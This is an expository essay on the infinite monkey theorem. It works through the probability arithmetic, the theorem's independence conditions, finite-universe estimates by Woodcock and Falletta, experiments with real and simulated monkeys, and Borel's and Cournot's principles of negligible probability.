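# Infinite-monkey arguments: what chance can and cannot produce, given enough time

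## The theorem and the arithmetic behind it

According to the infinite monkey theorem, a result in probability theory, a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random for an unlimited time will almost surely type any given finite text, including the complete works of Shakespeare. The monkey is a metaphor for any device that produces symbols at random, and the French mathematician Émile Borel used it in print in 1913. "Almost surely" means "with probability 1", which is slightly weaker than "certainly".

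The theorem takes half a page to prove, and people dispute only what follows from it. Some have used it to argue that blind chance, given long enough, could write a play, build a protein, start a nuclear war or let an artificial intelligence escape human control. Others use the same arithmetic to argue that such things are impossible. Supporting either conclusion requires two numbers, the chance that a single attempt succeeds and the number of attempts that are physically possible. The proof shows how to combine them.

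### Typing "banana"

MathWorld's *Infinite Monkey Theorem* gives the exact conditions. The keyboard has finitely many keys, at least two. Each keystroke is independent of the others, so knowing what the monkey has already typed doesn't help predict the next character. Every key has a fixed probability above zero of being pressed. Under these conditions, any given finite string will, with probability 1, appear infinitely often.

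The proof divides the monkey's typing into consecutive blocks and treats each block as one *attempt*. *Probability II*, a set of lecture notes from Durham University, uses the example of a typewriter with 50 equally likely keys and the word "banana", so each block is six characters long. There are 50⁶, or 15,625,000,000, possible blocks. The set of all possible outcomes is the *search space*, and the outcomes that count as success form the *target*. Here the target is a single string, so the *target share*, the fraction of the search space it fills, is one in about 15.6 billion. Because the keys are equally likely, this is also the chance, p, that any given block reads "banana".

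The chance that a block reads something else is 1 − p. The blocks have no keystrokes in common, so they are independent and their chances multiply. The chance of no "banana" in N blocks is therefore

(1 − p)^N.

A number between 0 and 1, multiplied by itself enough times, drops below any positive number. The chance of failure therefore tends to zero as N grows, and the chance that the monkey fails forever is zero. This proof ignores copies of the word that straddle two blocks, but counting them could only raise the chance of success.

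The chance of failure approaches zero slowly. By Durham's figures, it is above 99.99% after a million blocks, 52.73% after 10 billion and 0.17% after 100 billion. After the first copy appears, the process starts afresh, so the word keeps recurring. A billion blocks typed by one monkey give the same chance as one block typed by each of a billion monkeys.

The result extends from one text to all of them. One can list every finite string, shortest first, and each has probability zero of never appearing. The probability that at least one string never appears is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is zero. So the monkey almost surely types every finite text.

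The theorem does not require the keys to be equally likely either. For unequal keys, MathWorld multiplies the separate chances of the letters. A proof on MIT OpenCourseWare does the same for a biased coin: a pattern of heads and tails has a chance above zero as long as both faces do. Unequal keys do change the wait, however. A process's *sampling distribution* is the set of probabilities with which it produces its outcomes, and it need not be uniform over the search space. If the monkey favours the keys b, a and n and hits each of them one time in ten, p is one in a million, and "banana" arrives about 15,000 times sooner than with equally likely keys. If it hits each of them one time in a thousand, p is one in a billion billion.

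### How long it takes

For small p the formula has a simpler form. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so (1 − p)^N is very nearly e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is then

1 − e^(−Np).

The result now depends only on Np, the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success in each. This product is the number of *expected successes*, the average count over many repetitions of the whole experiment. Ten billion blocks give Np = 0.64, and e^(−0.64) is 0.527, which matches Durham's 52.73%.

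| Expected successes (Np) | Chance of at least one success | Blocks, for "banana" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 156 million |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.6 billion |
| 0.69 | 50% | 10.8 billion |
| 1 | 63% | 15.6 billion |
| 3 | 95% | 47 billion |
| 4.6 | 99% | 72 billion |
| 10 | 99.995% | 156 billion |

When Np, the expected number of successes, is far below 1, the chance of any success is almost equal to Np, so a process with an Np of one millionth will almost certainly never succeed. Failure becomes similarly improbable when Np is far above 1. The shift from near-certain failure to near-certain success spans only two or three powers of ten in Np, whereas p may have thousands of zeros after the decimal point, so a rough estimate of Np is usually good enough.

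The average waiting time, W, is 1/p attempts. The monkey must make one attempt, and with chance 1 − p it is then back where it started, so W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. After 1/p attempts, the chance that every attempt has failed is still about 37%. A 99% chance of success requires about 4.6/p attempts, because e^(−4.6) is about one in a hundred, and each further tenfold reduction in the chance of failure requires another 2.3/p attempts.

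Past failures do not shorten the wait, so a monkey that has typed rubbish for a billion years is no nearer to "banana" than one that starts today. Its chance of typing the word in the next period, given that it has not done so yet, is constant. Risk analysts call this chance the *hazard rate*.

Counting in separate six-keystroke blocks gives an average wait for "banana" of 50⁶ blocks, or about 94 billion keystrokes. But the word can begin at any keystroke, and Durham University gives the true average as exactly 50⁶ keystrokes, a sixth of that. The exact figure depends on the spelling. "Aaaaaa" is just as likely as "banana" at any given position, but it takes about 2% longer to first appear because its copies come in overlapping clumps with longer gaps between them. These differences don't matter for order-of-magnitude estimates.

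Each extra character multiplies the number of possible texts, and with it the average waiting time, by the number of keys. On a 50-key keyboard, "banana" takes 15.6 billion keystrokes on average and "bananas" takes 781 billion. Fifty times as much typing adds only one letter, so the length a monkey can reach grows with the logarithm of the time available. Lecture notes from UC Irvine state this as a theorem for a 26-letter keyboard and a Shakespearean text that begins TOBEORNOTTOBE. The length of the longest opening stretch of the text typed by keystroke n, divided by the logarithm of n to base 26, almost surely tends to 1 as n grows. A billion keystrokes should thus produce about TOBEOR and a trillion about TOBEORNO. The full thirteen letters take some 2.5 billion billion keystrokes.

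### What "almost surely" leaves open

The theorem gives success a probability of 1, but an event with probability 1 is not logically certain to happen. A monkey could type the letter G forever and never produce "banana". The probability of this is zero, because the chance of n Gs in a row is 1/50ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Every other infinite output specified in advance also has probability zero, yet the monkey must produce one of these outputs, so an event of probability zero can happen.

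This is also why the theorem applies only to finite texts. The chance that the monkey ever starts typing the digits of pi and continues forever is zero, though it will almost surely type the first million digits infinitely many times.

The monkey's chance of having typed the word never reaches 1 in a finite time. After N blocks, the chance that none of them matches the word is (1 − p)^N, which is still above zero, so there is no deadline by which the word must have appeared. "Sooner or later" is a fair summary of the theorem only if "later" can mean any length of time.

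### Two conditions people drop

Outside the typewriter example, attempts seldom all have the same chance of success, and they are seldom independent. Two results called the Borel–Cantelli lemmas cover the general case. If the first attempt succeeds with chance p₁, the second with chance p₂, and so on, the running total of these chances is the expected number of successes, as before.

The first lemma applies when the attempts' chances of success add up to a finite total. Then, with probability 1, there will be only finitely many successes, and possibly none. This is because the chance of any success after attempt n is at most the sum of the chances still to come, and if the total is finite, that sum shrinks to zero as n grows. The UC Irvine notes use this lemma to put an upper limit on the longest run of Shakespeare. The second lemma applies when the total grows without limit and the attempts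 are independent, in which case there will be infinitely many successes with probability 1.

So eventual success can be certain even if the chances shrink, provided they shrink slowly enough. Suppose the attempts are independent and their chances of success are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. The sum of these chances is infinite, and the chance that the first N attempts all fail is exactly 1/(N + 1), which tends to zero. If the chances are instead the squares of those fractions, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on, their sum is only about 0.64, and the chance of unbroken failure never falls below one half. The first ten attempts bring the chance of success to 45%, and all later attempts together add less than five percentage points. Both sequences are endless and allow success on any attempt, but only the first makes it certain eventually. When a yearly risk falls over time, whether the event is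 certain to happen eventually also depends on how fast the risk falls.

The theorem's other condition is that the attempts are independent. Suppose somebody tosses a coin before the monkey starts and removes the b key if it lands tails. Before the toss, each block has half its usual chance p of reading "banana". Over endless blocks these chances still add up to infinity, but the chance that the word ever appears is only one half, because every attempt depends on the same toss. In a stranger example from Durham University, a number X is picked at random between 0 and 1, and attempt n succeeds if X is smaller than 1/n. The chances of success are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity. But whatever X is, 1/n eventually drops below it, and from then on every attempt fails.

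The argument does not need full independence. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance δ of success, whatever happened in the earlier ones, then the chance of N failures in a row is at most (1 − δ)^N, and the same proof works. Real monkeys might meet this weaker condition, though the MIT notes remark that it is hard to believe they would type independent letters.

The chance of at least one success in N attempts is never more than the sum of the chances for each attempt, even if the attempts depend on one another. So if p is correct and the expected number of successes, Np, is tiny, success will practically never happen, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the attempts are dependent, a large Np is not enough to show that success is bound to happen.

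### An infinite troop and its finite parts

In *Infinity in computable probability* (2011), McKubre-Jordens and Wilson argue that certain success for an infinite troop of monkeys can imply very little about the chances of any finite troop. They consider an endless line of monkeys, each of which types one string of a fixed length, and let the chances differ from monkey to monkey. For any target text and any bound, say one in a million, they construct a computable assignment of chances. Under this assignment, they claim, it is impossible by classical reasoning that no monkey in the infinite troop produces the text, yet the chance that any given finite troop produces it stays below the bound, however large the troop.

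In ordinary probability theory, the two claims cannot both be true of the same monkeys. The chance that the infinite troop succeeds is the limit of the chances for the first ten monkeys, the first thousand, the first million and so on. Durham University proves this among its first results. If all of those chances are below one in a million, their limit cannot be higher than one in a million.

McKubre-Jordens and Wilson find a way out through logic. They work in recursive constructive mathematics, where every object must come from an algorithm. The only real numbers are then the computable ones, those that a program can calculate to any precision. According to *Computable Closed Euclidean Subsets with and without Computable Points*, one can enclose all of them in a set of intervals whose total length is as small as one likes. To do this, one runs every possible program side by side. When program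 number n produces a good enough approximation to a number, one puts an interval around it, half as long as the one allotted to program n − 1. Programs that never produce an approximation get no interval. Every computable number has a program, so it is eventually covered, and because the allotted lengths halve each time, their sum can be kept within the chosen total.

As a simpler picture than a troop of typists, suppose we pick a point between 0 and 1, and monkey n succeeds if the point lies in interval n. Any finite number of the intervals covers next to nothing. But for a mathematician who admits only computable points, every point lies in some interval, so some monkey must succeed. For a classical mathematician, nearly all points are non-computable. *From foundations to applications* (2026), which discusses covers of this kind, notes that they leave out some of those points, and if the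 total length is tiny, they leave out almost all of them. On the classical view, then, the infinite troop almost certainly fails, as any finite troop does.

Wilson (2020), in *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic*, calls the contradiction only apparent, because the two claims belong to different logical systems that he is deliberately comparing. He adds that such assignments of chances are vanishingly rare. But his argument for the classical half wrongly assumes that the chance of unbroken failure must tend to zero because it is a product of factors below 1. If the chances of success are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and their product tends to one half. The result is best read as a discovery about computable mathematics, not as a description of a troop of monkeys that anyone could meet under ordinary probability.

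A weaker version holds by the same logic if we fix the size of the finite troop first. Suppose we want a trillion monkeys to have at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing the text. We can meet that bound by giving each monkey in an infinite line an independent chance of one in a billion billion. The first trillion will then probably fail, although the infinite line will almost surely succeed. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about any finite number of attempts unless p, each monkey's chance of success, is specified. Woodcock and Falletta therefore consider finite troops and finite time in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*.

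### Five questions

Whether the thing in question is a play, a protein or an escape, the arithmetic asks for the same information.

1. How large is the search space? For a text it is the number of keys raised to the power of the length.

2. What share of it counts as success? The target is seldom a single string. A reader who will accept "banana" with at most one wrong letter has 295 acceptable strings (the word itself, and 49 wrong keys in each of six places), and the average wait falls from 15.6 billion blocks to 53 million. An argument that infers how likely an outcome is from its share of the possibilities is a *counting argument*. It works only as far as the sampling distribution is close to uniform.

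3. How many attempts are there? This includes whether they depend on a common cause, and whether their chances dwindle.

4. Does anything steer them? The monkey performs a *blind search*: it draws outcomes without using anything learned from earlier draws. The opposite is *cumulative selection*, which keeps partial successes and builds later attempts on them. Let the monkey type until it hits b, lock that letter, type until it hits a, and so on through the word. Each letter takes 50 keystrokes on average, so "banana" takes 300.

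5. Can anyone, or anything, recognise success and keep it? The monkey that needs 300 keystrokes relies on a device that knows a right letter when it appears. The blind monkey's "banana" lies somewhere among billions of other characters, and is worth nothing to a person who cannot find it. Some outcomes need no reader, of course. A bomb that goes off by accident has gone off, whether or not anybody was looking for it.

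## Typing Shakespeare before the universe ends

In 2024 Woodcock and Falletta, two researchers in Sydney, estimated p, the chance of success per attempt, and the number of attempts possible in a finite universe.

The model's typists are chimpanzees, chosen as our closest relatives. Each has a keyboard with 30 equally likely keys, enough for the alphabet and some punctuation, and presses one key a second, day and night, for a working life of 10^9 seconds, or just over 30 years. About 200,000 chimpanzees are alive today. The model ignores breeding and food, and holds that number constant until the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains, in about 10^100 years. This gives a total of 6.4 × 10^103 working lives, or 6.4 × 10^112 keystrokes.

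To find the chance that a phrase of L characters appears in N keystrokes, they count the sequences that contain it. The phrase can start in N − L + 1 places, and the remaining N − L keystrokes can be anything, which gives (N − L + 1) × 30^(N − L) sequences. This counts a sequence twice if the phrase occurs in it twice, so they subtract the pairs, add back the triples, and so on. Nobody could work out that sum for a long text, so they approximate it with the exponential rule from the previous section, where p is 1/30^L. When they have only a text's word count, they assume 5.7 characters per word, including the space.

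| Text | Characters | Average wait in keystrokes | Chance in one chimp's lifetime | Chance in the lifetimes of all living chimps | Chance before heat death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bananas" | 7 | 2.2 × 10^10 | 5% | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| "I chimp, therefore I am" | 23 | 9.4 × 10^33 | 10^−25 | 2 × 10^−20 | almost 1 |
| *Curious George* | 10,260 | 10^15,155 | 10^−15,146 | 2 × 10^−15,141 | 6.4 × 10^−15,043 |
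| *Planet of the Apes* | 473,100 | 10^698,826 | 10^−698,817 | 2 × 10^−698,812 | 6.4 × 10^−698,714 |
| All of Shakespeare | 5.04 million | 10^7,448,366 | 10^−7,448,357 | 2 × 10^−7,448,352 | 6.4 × 10^−7,448,254 |

Monkeys typing at random have no realistic hope of producing even *Curious George*, a children's picture book of about 1,800 words, before the universe ends. The chance of their typing Shakespeare's works, written as a decimal, would have more zeros after the point than the works have characters.

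The troop succeeds in typing only one text longer than a single word, "I chimp, therefore I am", and only because the heat death is so far off. Typing it takes 200,000 chimpanzees about 1.5 × 10^21 years on average, around 100 billion times the present age of the universe. If they had started at the Big Bang, they could by now expect to have typed a given phrase of 15 characters.

### Seventy-six characters

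The longest phrase the troop could expect to type is about 76 characters long. The troop makes 6.4 × 10^112 keystrokes in total, and the expected number of copies of a phrase of L characters is 1 when 30^L equals that total, so L = log₃₀(6.4 × 10^112) ≈ 76.4.

Suppose the target is Hamlet's soliloquy, and the four spare keys are the space, comma, colon and apostrophe. The first 76 characters run from "To be, or not to be" to "nobler in the mind t", and the troop has a 97% chance of typing them at some point before the heat death. The chance of typing the first 77, which adds the "o" of "to suffer", is 11%. For 78 characters it is 0.4%, and for 80 it is about one in 230,000.

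A million times more monkeys would lengthen the phrase by four characters. Replacing the 200,000 chimpanzees with 10^80 of them, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, would bring it to 126 characters. If each of those pressed a key every 5 × 10^−44 seconds (the Planck time, the shortest meaningful interval in current physics), the phrase would grow to 156. Because the length grows so slowly, the result depends little on Woodcock and Falletta's assumptions. If the heat death comes a thousand times later than they suppose, the phrase gains two characters.

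A larger target helps about as little. If a match can begin anywhere in Shakespeare's works, there are some five million starting points, so a random string is about five million times more likely to match. That increases the longest match from 76 characters to about 80.

### What fails in a finite world

Woodcock and Falletta write that they "reject" the theorem's conclusions as "potentially misleading within our finite universe", and that their evaluation "effectively contradicts" a famous piece of folk mathematics. It is fair to call the conclusions misleading, but a calculation that stops at 6.4 × 10^112 keystrokes can't contradict a theorem about unlimited typing. Their own formula implies the theorem. *It's not to be. Universe too short for Shakespeare* (2024), a press release from their university, the University of Technology Sydney, more carefully describes the theorem as true but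 somewhat misleading.

Their figures refute an inference that people draw from the theorem, that a very long time is as good as an infinite one. Woodcock makes this point in Yale Scientific's *Sorry, Shakespeare*, remarking that many people take infinity to mean the biggest number they can relate to. The paper compares the theorem to the St. Petersburg paradox, a coin-tossing game whose average winnings are infinite in theory. Nearly all of that average comes from prizes too large for any bank to pay, much as nearly all of the monkey's chance of success comes after the universe ends.

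Chance can still produce something of interest in finite time. By Woodcock's own model, the troop would type "I chimp, therefore I am" about 7 × 10^78 times before the universe ended. He also told Yale Scientific that the chance of "even a coherent sentence arising at random" is vanishingly small, which is true of a single chimpanzee typing a long sentence but not of the whole troop typing a short one. Whether chance can produce a text depends on how its length compares with the 76-character limit, and *Hamlet* is roughly two thousand times too long.

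### A better typist

All this assumes that the typist knows nothing about English. A typist who favoured common letters would do better, and we can use information theory to calculate by how much. Claude Shannon, who founded the field, measured the unpredictability of a text in bits per character. If a typist's habits match the statistics of the text and leave b bits of uncertainty per character, the typist is equivalent to a monkey choosing among 2^b equally likely keys. The chance of typing n characters correctly is about 2^(−bn).

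*Hamlet* has about 130,000 letters and 30,000 words, or about 160,000 characters if we count only letters and spaces, which can be typed on a keyboard with 27 keys. If every key is equally likely, there are 4.75 bits of uncertainty per character. Shannon calculated that this falls to 4.03 bits for a typist who knows how often each letter and the space occur in English, and to 3.32 for one who also knows how often each character follows each other character. In 1951 he had people guess a text letter by letter, and estimated from their guesses that the uncertainty falls to between 0.6 and 1.3 bits when they know the preceding hundred characters.

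| What the typist knows | Bits per character | Equally likely keys | Chance of *Hamlet* per attempt | Characters reached in 6.4 × 10^112 keystrokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.75 | 27 | 10^−229,000 | 79 |
| Letter frequencies | 4.03 | 16 | 10^−194,000 | 93 |
| Frequencies of letter pairs | 3.32 | 10 | 10^−160,000 | 113 |
| English, at Shannon's upper estimate | 1.3 | 2.5 | 10^−63,000 | 288 |
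| English, at Shannon's lower estimate | 0.6 | 1.5 | 10^−29,000 | 625 |

If the monkeys knew English as well as Shannon's volunteers, they would be at least 10^166,000 times more likely to type *Hamlet*, but still could not be expected to finish it before the universe ends. The longest passage they could expect to type in that time would increase from a line and a half of verse to a paragraph. These figures probably overstate how much knowing English would help, since the volunteers were guessing modern prose and Shakespeare's English is less familiar.

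To expect one *Hamlet* from the same number of keystrokes, a typist would need about a 99.84% chance of getting each character right, given everything before it, or about one mistake every 600 characters on average. A typist this accurate has more or less memorised the play, as a language model trained on it might.

In 1979 the Yale physicist William Bennett used a computer to simulate monkeys typing with letter statistics adjusted to match Shakespeare's. The closest they came to "To be, or not to be, that is the question" began "TO DEA NOW NAT TO BE WILL AND THEM BE DOES", which looks much more like English than uniform typing does.

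Even if the typist still hits keys at random, the chance of success rises if the reader accepts errors. IFLScience's *Researchers Tested Whether Infinite Monkeys Could Write Shakespeare With Actual Monkeys* quotes the mathematician Ian Stewart, who points out that a monkey would produce vast numbers of texts with one wrong character before a perfect one, and even more with two wrong. *Hamlet* typed on 27 keys has about 4.2 million versions with exactly one wrong character. Accepting them all makes success about 4.2 million times as likely, but the chance of a perfect copy is only about 10^−229,000. Allowing errors in 1% of the characters raises the chance to about 10^−223,000, and allowing errors in half of them raises it to about 10^−68,000.

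### People mashing keys

People typing at random don't hit every key equally often, nor do they produce fluent English. In *Simulating Keystroke and Computing the Theoretical Probability of Infinite Monkey Theorem*, Yi, Jiang and Zhou (2025) blindfolded 30 volunteers and asked them to hit a keyboard at random without typing any words from memory. The volunteers typed about 760 characters a minute. Yi, Jiang and Zhou used about 100,000 of these characters to estimate how likely each character is to follow each other character. These estimates form a Markov model, in which the chances for the next keystroke depend only on the current one.

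According to the model, a person mashing keys has a chance of about 10^−134 of typing the first 78 characters of *Hamlet*. The wait given in the abstract is for these characters alone, although the abstract presents it as the wait for the play. Yi and colleagues call the result surprisingly low but give no figure for uniform typing. Their model allows 96 different characters, including capitals and symbols, so a uniform typist would get the 78 right with a chance of about 10^−155. Mashing therefore did around 10^20 times better than uniform typing on the same keyboard, probably because people hit letters and the space bar much more often than symbols such as curly brackets. It did far worse than a monkey on a 30-key typewriter, which has no capitals or curly brackets.

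At the 79th character, the model's estimate drops to zero. The text requires a capital P followed by an e, and none of the volunteers had typed that pair. The zero reflects a gap in the data. There are 9,216 possible pairs of 96 characters, so 100,000 keystrokes provide only about eleven examples of each on average, and far fewer of the rare ones. But if the chance of "Pe" really were zero, the theorem would no longer apply, and no amount of time would produce *Hamlet*.

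### Six macaques

In 2002, lecturers and students from the University of Plymouth used a £2,000 Arts Council grant to leave a computer with six Sulawesi crested macaques at Paignton Zoo in Devon. The monkeys attacked the computer before typing much. Reports of how long they had it range from a month to more than seven weeks. Their output appeared as a book, *Notes Towards the Complete Works of Shakespeare* (Elmo, Gum and colleagues, 2002), credited to the macaques.

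The book contains five pages of typing, or over ten thousand characters, which one of Woodcock and Falletta's chimpanzees would produce in about three hours. Most of it is the letter s, in unbroken runs that go on for pages, with shorter runs of g, q and a. Towards the end there is a more varied patch of j, l, m, n and v. Only sixteen letters occur, the only vowel among them is a, and Elmo and the others never typed three of the letters needed for "To be".

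Six macaques typing for a few weeks could not have disproved the old adage about monkeys and Shakespeare, although The Independent reported that it had been "proven wrong". Ideal random typists would also have produced no Shakespeare in that time. The macaques did show that monkeys are poor random typists. They hit some keys more often than others, and their keystrokes were not independent, since an s was almost always followed by another s. Mike Phillips, who ran the university institute involved, said afterwards that monkeys aren't random generators, and that these had seemed interested in what happened on the screen when they typed a letter.

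### Simulated monkeys, with and without help

De Moraes Silva (2024), in *'To be, or not to be, that is the Question'*, wrote a program that draws random strings of letters and spaces until one matches the opening of that line. The search is blind because the program keeps nothing from earlier attempts. Over ten runs, it needed an average of 60 attempts to produce "T", about 3,100 for "To", and 345 million for "To be", which took 18 minutes. The program draws from 53 characters, so the expected average for "To be" is 53^5, or about 418 million attempts. Individual runs ranged from 43 million to 1.16 billion attempts, a normal spread for blind search.

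The program never got past "To be", and it never could, because the next character is a comma, which the generator doesn't include. De Moraes Silva still extrapolated from these averages to 2.7 × 10^69 attempts for the full line of 41 characters. Scientific American's *The Mathematical Case for Monkeys Producing Shakespeare* gives the wait as about 9 × 10^58 years, correcting a factor-of-a-thousand error in the preprint.

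Jesse Anderson, an American programmer, had apparently done much better in 2011, when newspapers reported that his million virtual monkeys had recreated Shakespeare. *Few Million Monkeys Randomly Recreate Shakespeare* (Blackman, 2011) reproduces Anderson's own account, which dates the start to 21 August. The monkeys, running on Amazon's cloud computers, produced random nine-letter strings. The program kept each string that occurred anywhere in Shakespeare's works and discarded the rest. By 23 September it had completed the poem *A Lover's Complaint*, according to Boing Boing's *Virtual monkeys recreate Shakespeare* (2011). GovLoop's *A Million Monkeys Demonstrate the Power of Hadoop* reports that it completed the last work, *The Taming of the Shrew*, on 6 October, after 7.5 trillion strings.

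There are 26^9, or about 5.4 trillion, possible strings of nine letters, so 7.5 trillion attempts give any particular one a 75% chance of turning up. Nearly every letter in Shakespeare belongs to nine overlapping strings, and a match with any of them would fill in that letter. The chance of missing all nine is about four in a million. That would leave only a handful of gaps in the complete works, so Anderson's success was unsurprising given the number of attempts.

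The linguistics blog Language Log's *A few million monkeys (yawn)* objected at the time that with one-letter strings, nearly every attempt would match and the job would take microseconds. Two-letter strings would take slightly longer and be just as sure to succeed. Anderson's monkeys drew each string blindly, but the program already had the complete text and kept every fragment that matched, so the project as a whole was not a blind search for Shakespeare. The monkeys never had to get more than nine letters right in a row. A later simulation, described in monkeys.zip's *Week 2 Update*, likewise collected every two- and three-letter word in Shakespeare within two weeks of its launch, including all 29,521 instances of "the".

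The time this method takes depends mainly on the length of the fragments and hardly at all on the length of the text. Each letter added to the fragments multiplies the time by 26. At Anderson's speed, ten-letter fragments would have taken about three years and twelve-letter fragments about 2,200. Fragments of 30 letters, just long enough to hold "To be, or not to be, that is the question" without its spaces and punctuation, would have taken more than 10^28 years.

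## Gases, brains and probabilities too small to matter

The typing monkeys began as an illustration in physics. In *La mécanique statique et l'irréversibilité*, Borel (1913) imagined a million monkeys trained to hit typewriter keys at random, ten hours a day for a year. Their pages might contain an exact copy of every book in the world's richest libraries. Borel wanted readers to see how unlikely that was, and then to accept that a gas is even less likely to break the laws of statistical physics, however briefly. He used a finite number of monkeys and a finite time to illustrate something that does not happen. Plus Magazine's *outer space monkey business* dates the monkeys to 1909, but historians usually cite the 1913 article.

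Two gases that start on opposite sides of a box will mix, and nobody has ever seen them separate again. The mechanics of a single molecule would allow it, since every collision could equally well run backwards. In the 1870s the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained that the separated arrangements are such a tiny share of all possible arrangements that the molecules practically never reach them. According to Bru, in *Borel, Émile*, Borel had this case of two gases in mind. Arthur Eddington gave the more familiar version, in which a single gas gathers in one half of its container.

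A molecule moving freely in a container is as likely to be in the left half as in the right, and in a thin gas the molecules hardly affect one another. The chance that all n molecules are in the left half at a given moment is therefore 2^−n.

| Molecules | Chance that all are in the left half |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 50 | 10^−15 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^−31 |
| 1,000 | 10^−301 |
| 10^27 (the air in a small room) | 10^(−3 × 10^26) |

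Suppose there are 130 million different books in the world, each a million characters long. The chance of typing them all at random in one attempt on a 30-key typewriter is about 10^(−1.9 × 10^14). All the air in a cube 0.3 millimetres across, the size of a grain of sand, has about the same chance of being in one half of it. In a whole room, the chance that the left half holds even a millionth more than its share of the air is also about 10^(−2 × 10^14).

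A gas rearranges itself continually, so the number of attempts matters too. Ravera (2012), in *Les urnes d'Ehrenfest*, calculates how long a starting arrangement takes to recur, using a model that the physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest devised early in the twentieth century. N numbered balls start in one urn, beside an empty one. Someone draws a number from 1 to N at random, moves that ball to the other urn, and repeats. Successive arrangements are not independent, since each differs from the last by one ball, but any arrangement can eventually lead to any other, which ensures that all the balls will some day return to the first urn. This takes 2^N draws on average, or 256 for eight balls. With 500 balls, more than 10,000 draws produced only small fluctuations around an even split. At one draw per nanosecond, 88 balls would take about 10 billion years to return, and each further ball would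 double the wait.

Eddington, an English astronomer, made the image famous in *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928). He wrote that an army of monkeys strumming on typewriters might write all the books in the British Museum, and that this was "decidedly more favourable" as a chance than all the molecules of a gas returning to one half of their vessel. His rival James Jeans retold the story in *The Mysterious Universe* (1930) and credited it to "Huxley". Readers took this to mean Thomas Henry Huxley, the biologist who championed Darwin, and a legend grew that he had used the monkeys against Bishop Samuel Wilberforce in the debate on evolution at Oxford on 30 June 1860. There is no evidence that he did, and typewriters were not yet on sale at the time.

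### The single law of chance

Borel (1929), in *Le calcul des probabilités et les sciences exactes*, took another example from Jeans, in which a pan of water placed on a fire might freeze instead of boiling. Borel wrote that a physicist cannot call this absolutely impossible, any more than the "miracle" of the typing monkeys, but should act as if it were.

Some rule like this is hard to do without, because probability theory alone only derives probabilities from other probabilities. If a coin is fair, a million tosses will very probably give between 49% and 51% heads. To predict that they *will*, we have to disregard the probability of about 5 × 10^−89 that they won't.

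Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, trace the rule to the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli, who argued in 1713 that one can treat a very high probability as "moral certainty". In 1843 the French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot went further, arguing that we can learn about the physical world from probability theory only because events of vanishingly small probability do not happen. For example, a heavy cone could in theory balance on its tip, but nobody will ever find one that does. Mathematicians now call this Cournot's principle. Borel called it "the only law of chance", according to *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024).

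The principle has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, an event of very small probability that we single out before a trial will not happen on that trial. In the weak form, such an event will happen very rarely over many trials. Borel held the strong form. Shafer and Vovk point out that the weak form covers only what usually happens, so to apply it to a particular trial we still have to assume that the usual thing has happened this time.

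Neither form specifies how small a probability must be to be negligible. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000. He took this to be a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the day, a risk that such a man ignores. By 1939 Borel had three thresholds. The TalkOrigins Archive, a website that answers creationist arguments, explains how he reached them in his popular books.

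Borel put the limit for a single person at one in a million, by analogy with the rate of traffic deaths in pre-war Paris. For the whole Earth, he divided this by a world population of roughly a billion, which gives 10^−15. On the cosmic scale he chose 10^−50. He estimated that there were 10^9 observable stars and that people could make 10^20 observations of each, or 10^29 in total. An event with a chance of 10^−50 per observation would almost certainly never occur in that many. Astronomers now believe the observable universe has up to 10^24 stars, which raises the total to 10^44 observations, but the event would still almost certainly never occur.

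Borel also considered the mixed gases on a "supercosmic" scale. He imagined a second universe containing as many copies of ours as ours has atoms, a third built from copies of the second in the same way, and so on a million times, with time stretched to match. If our universe has 10^80 atoms, the last one has 10^(80 million). That number is still far smaller than 10^(3 × 10^26), the odds against the gases separating, so a roomful of mixed gas would stay mixed even there.

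Borel's threshold of 10^−50 is a rule of thumb, though opponents of evolution sometimes cite it as a law of mathematics. Borel derived each of his thresholds from a rough count of attempts, and a larger count would call for a lower threshold. A daily risk of death of one in a million is negligible for one person today, but over 75 years it comes to 2.7%, and in a city of ten million it amounts to an average of ten deaths a day. In *The foundations of the calculus of probabilities*, the French mathematician Lévy (1954) gave the same warning about Cournot's principle, that a very small probability stops being negligible when multiplied by a large enough number.

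The physicists Charles Kittel and Herbert Kroemer did this multiplication in their textbook *Thermal Physics* (1980). Ten billion monkeys typing ten keys a second for 10^18 seconds, a little over twice the age of the universe, would have about a 10^−164,316 chance of producing *Hamlet*. They concluded that the probability of *Hamlet* is "zero in any operational sense of an event". This conclusion holds for any number of monkeys that could fit in the observable universe, but not for an unlimited number.

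### How many attempts a universe can hold

If the universe could have held at most N attempts at anything, a chance far below 1/N per attempt would be negligible everywhere. Two well-known bounds come from estimating N.

In *The Design Inference*, Dembski calculated a "universal probability bound" of 10^−150, roughly the chance that 500 fair coins all land heads. He started with the observable universe's elementary particles, which number about 10^80, and assumed that each can change state at most 10^45 times a second, a ceiling based on the Planck time. He allowed 10^25 seconds, more than ten million times the universe's present age. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^150 events, and the bound is one divided by that total. The count is very generous because it includes every change in a single particle as a complete attempt, whereas even one keystroke moves trillions of trillions of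 particles.

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, estimated in 2002 how many elementary logical operations the universe could have performed since the Big Bang. Under quantum mechanics, a system with energy E needs a time of at least h/4E, where h is Planck's constant, to pass from one state to a fully distinguishable one. This limits it to about 6 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule of energy. The matter within the distance that light has travelled since the Big Bang has an energy of roughly 10^69 joules, by E = mc², and 4 × 10^17 seconds have passed. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 10^120 operations.

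Lloyd's figure is 10^30 times smaller than Dembski's, partly because Dembski allowed so much extra time and partly because the universe does not have enough energy to drive every particle at the maximum rate. Dembski later adopted Lloyd's figure of 10^120.

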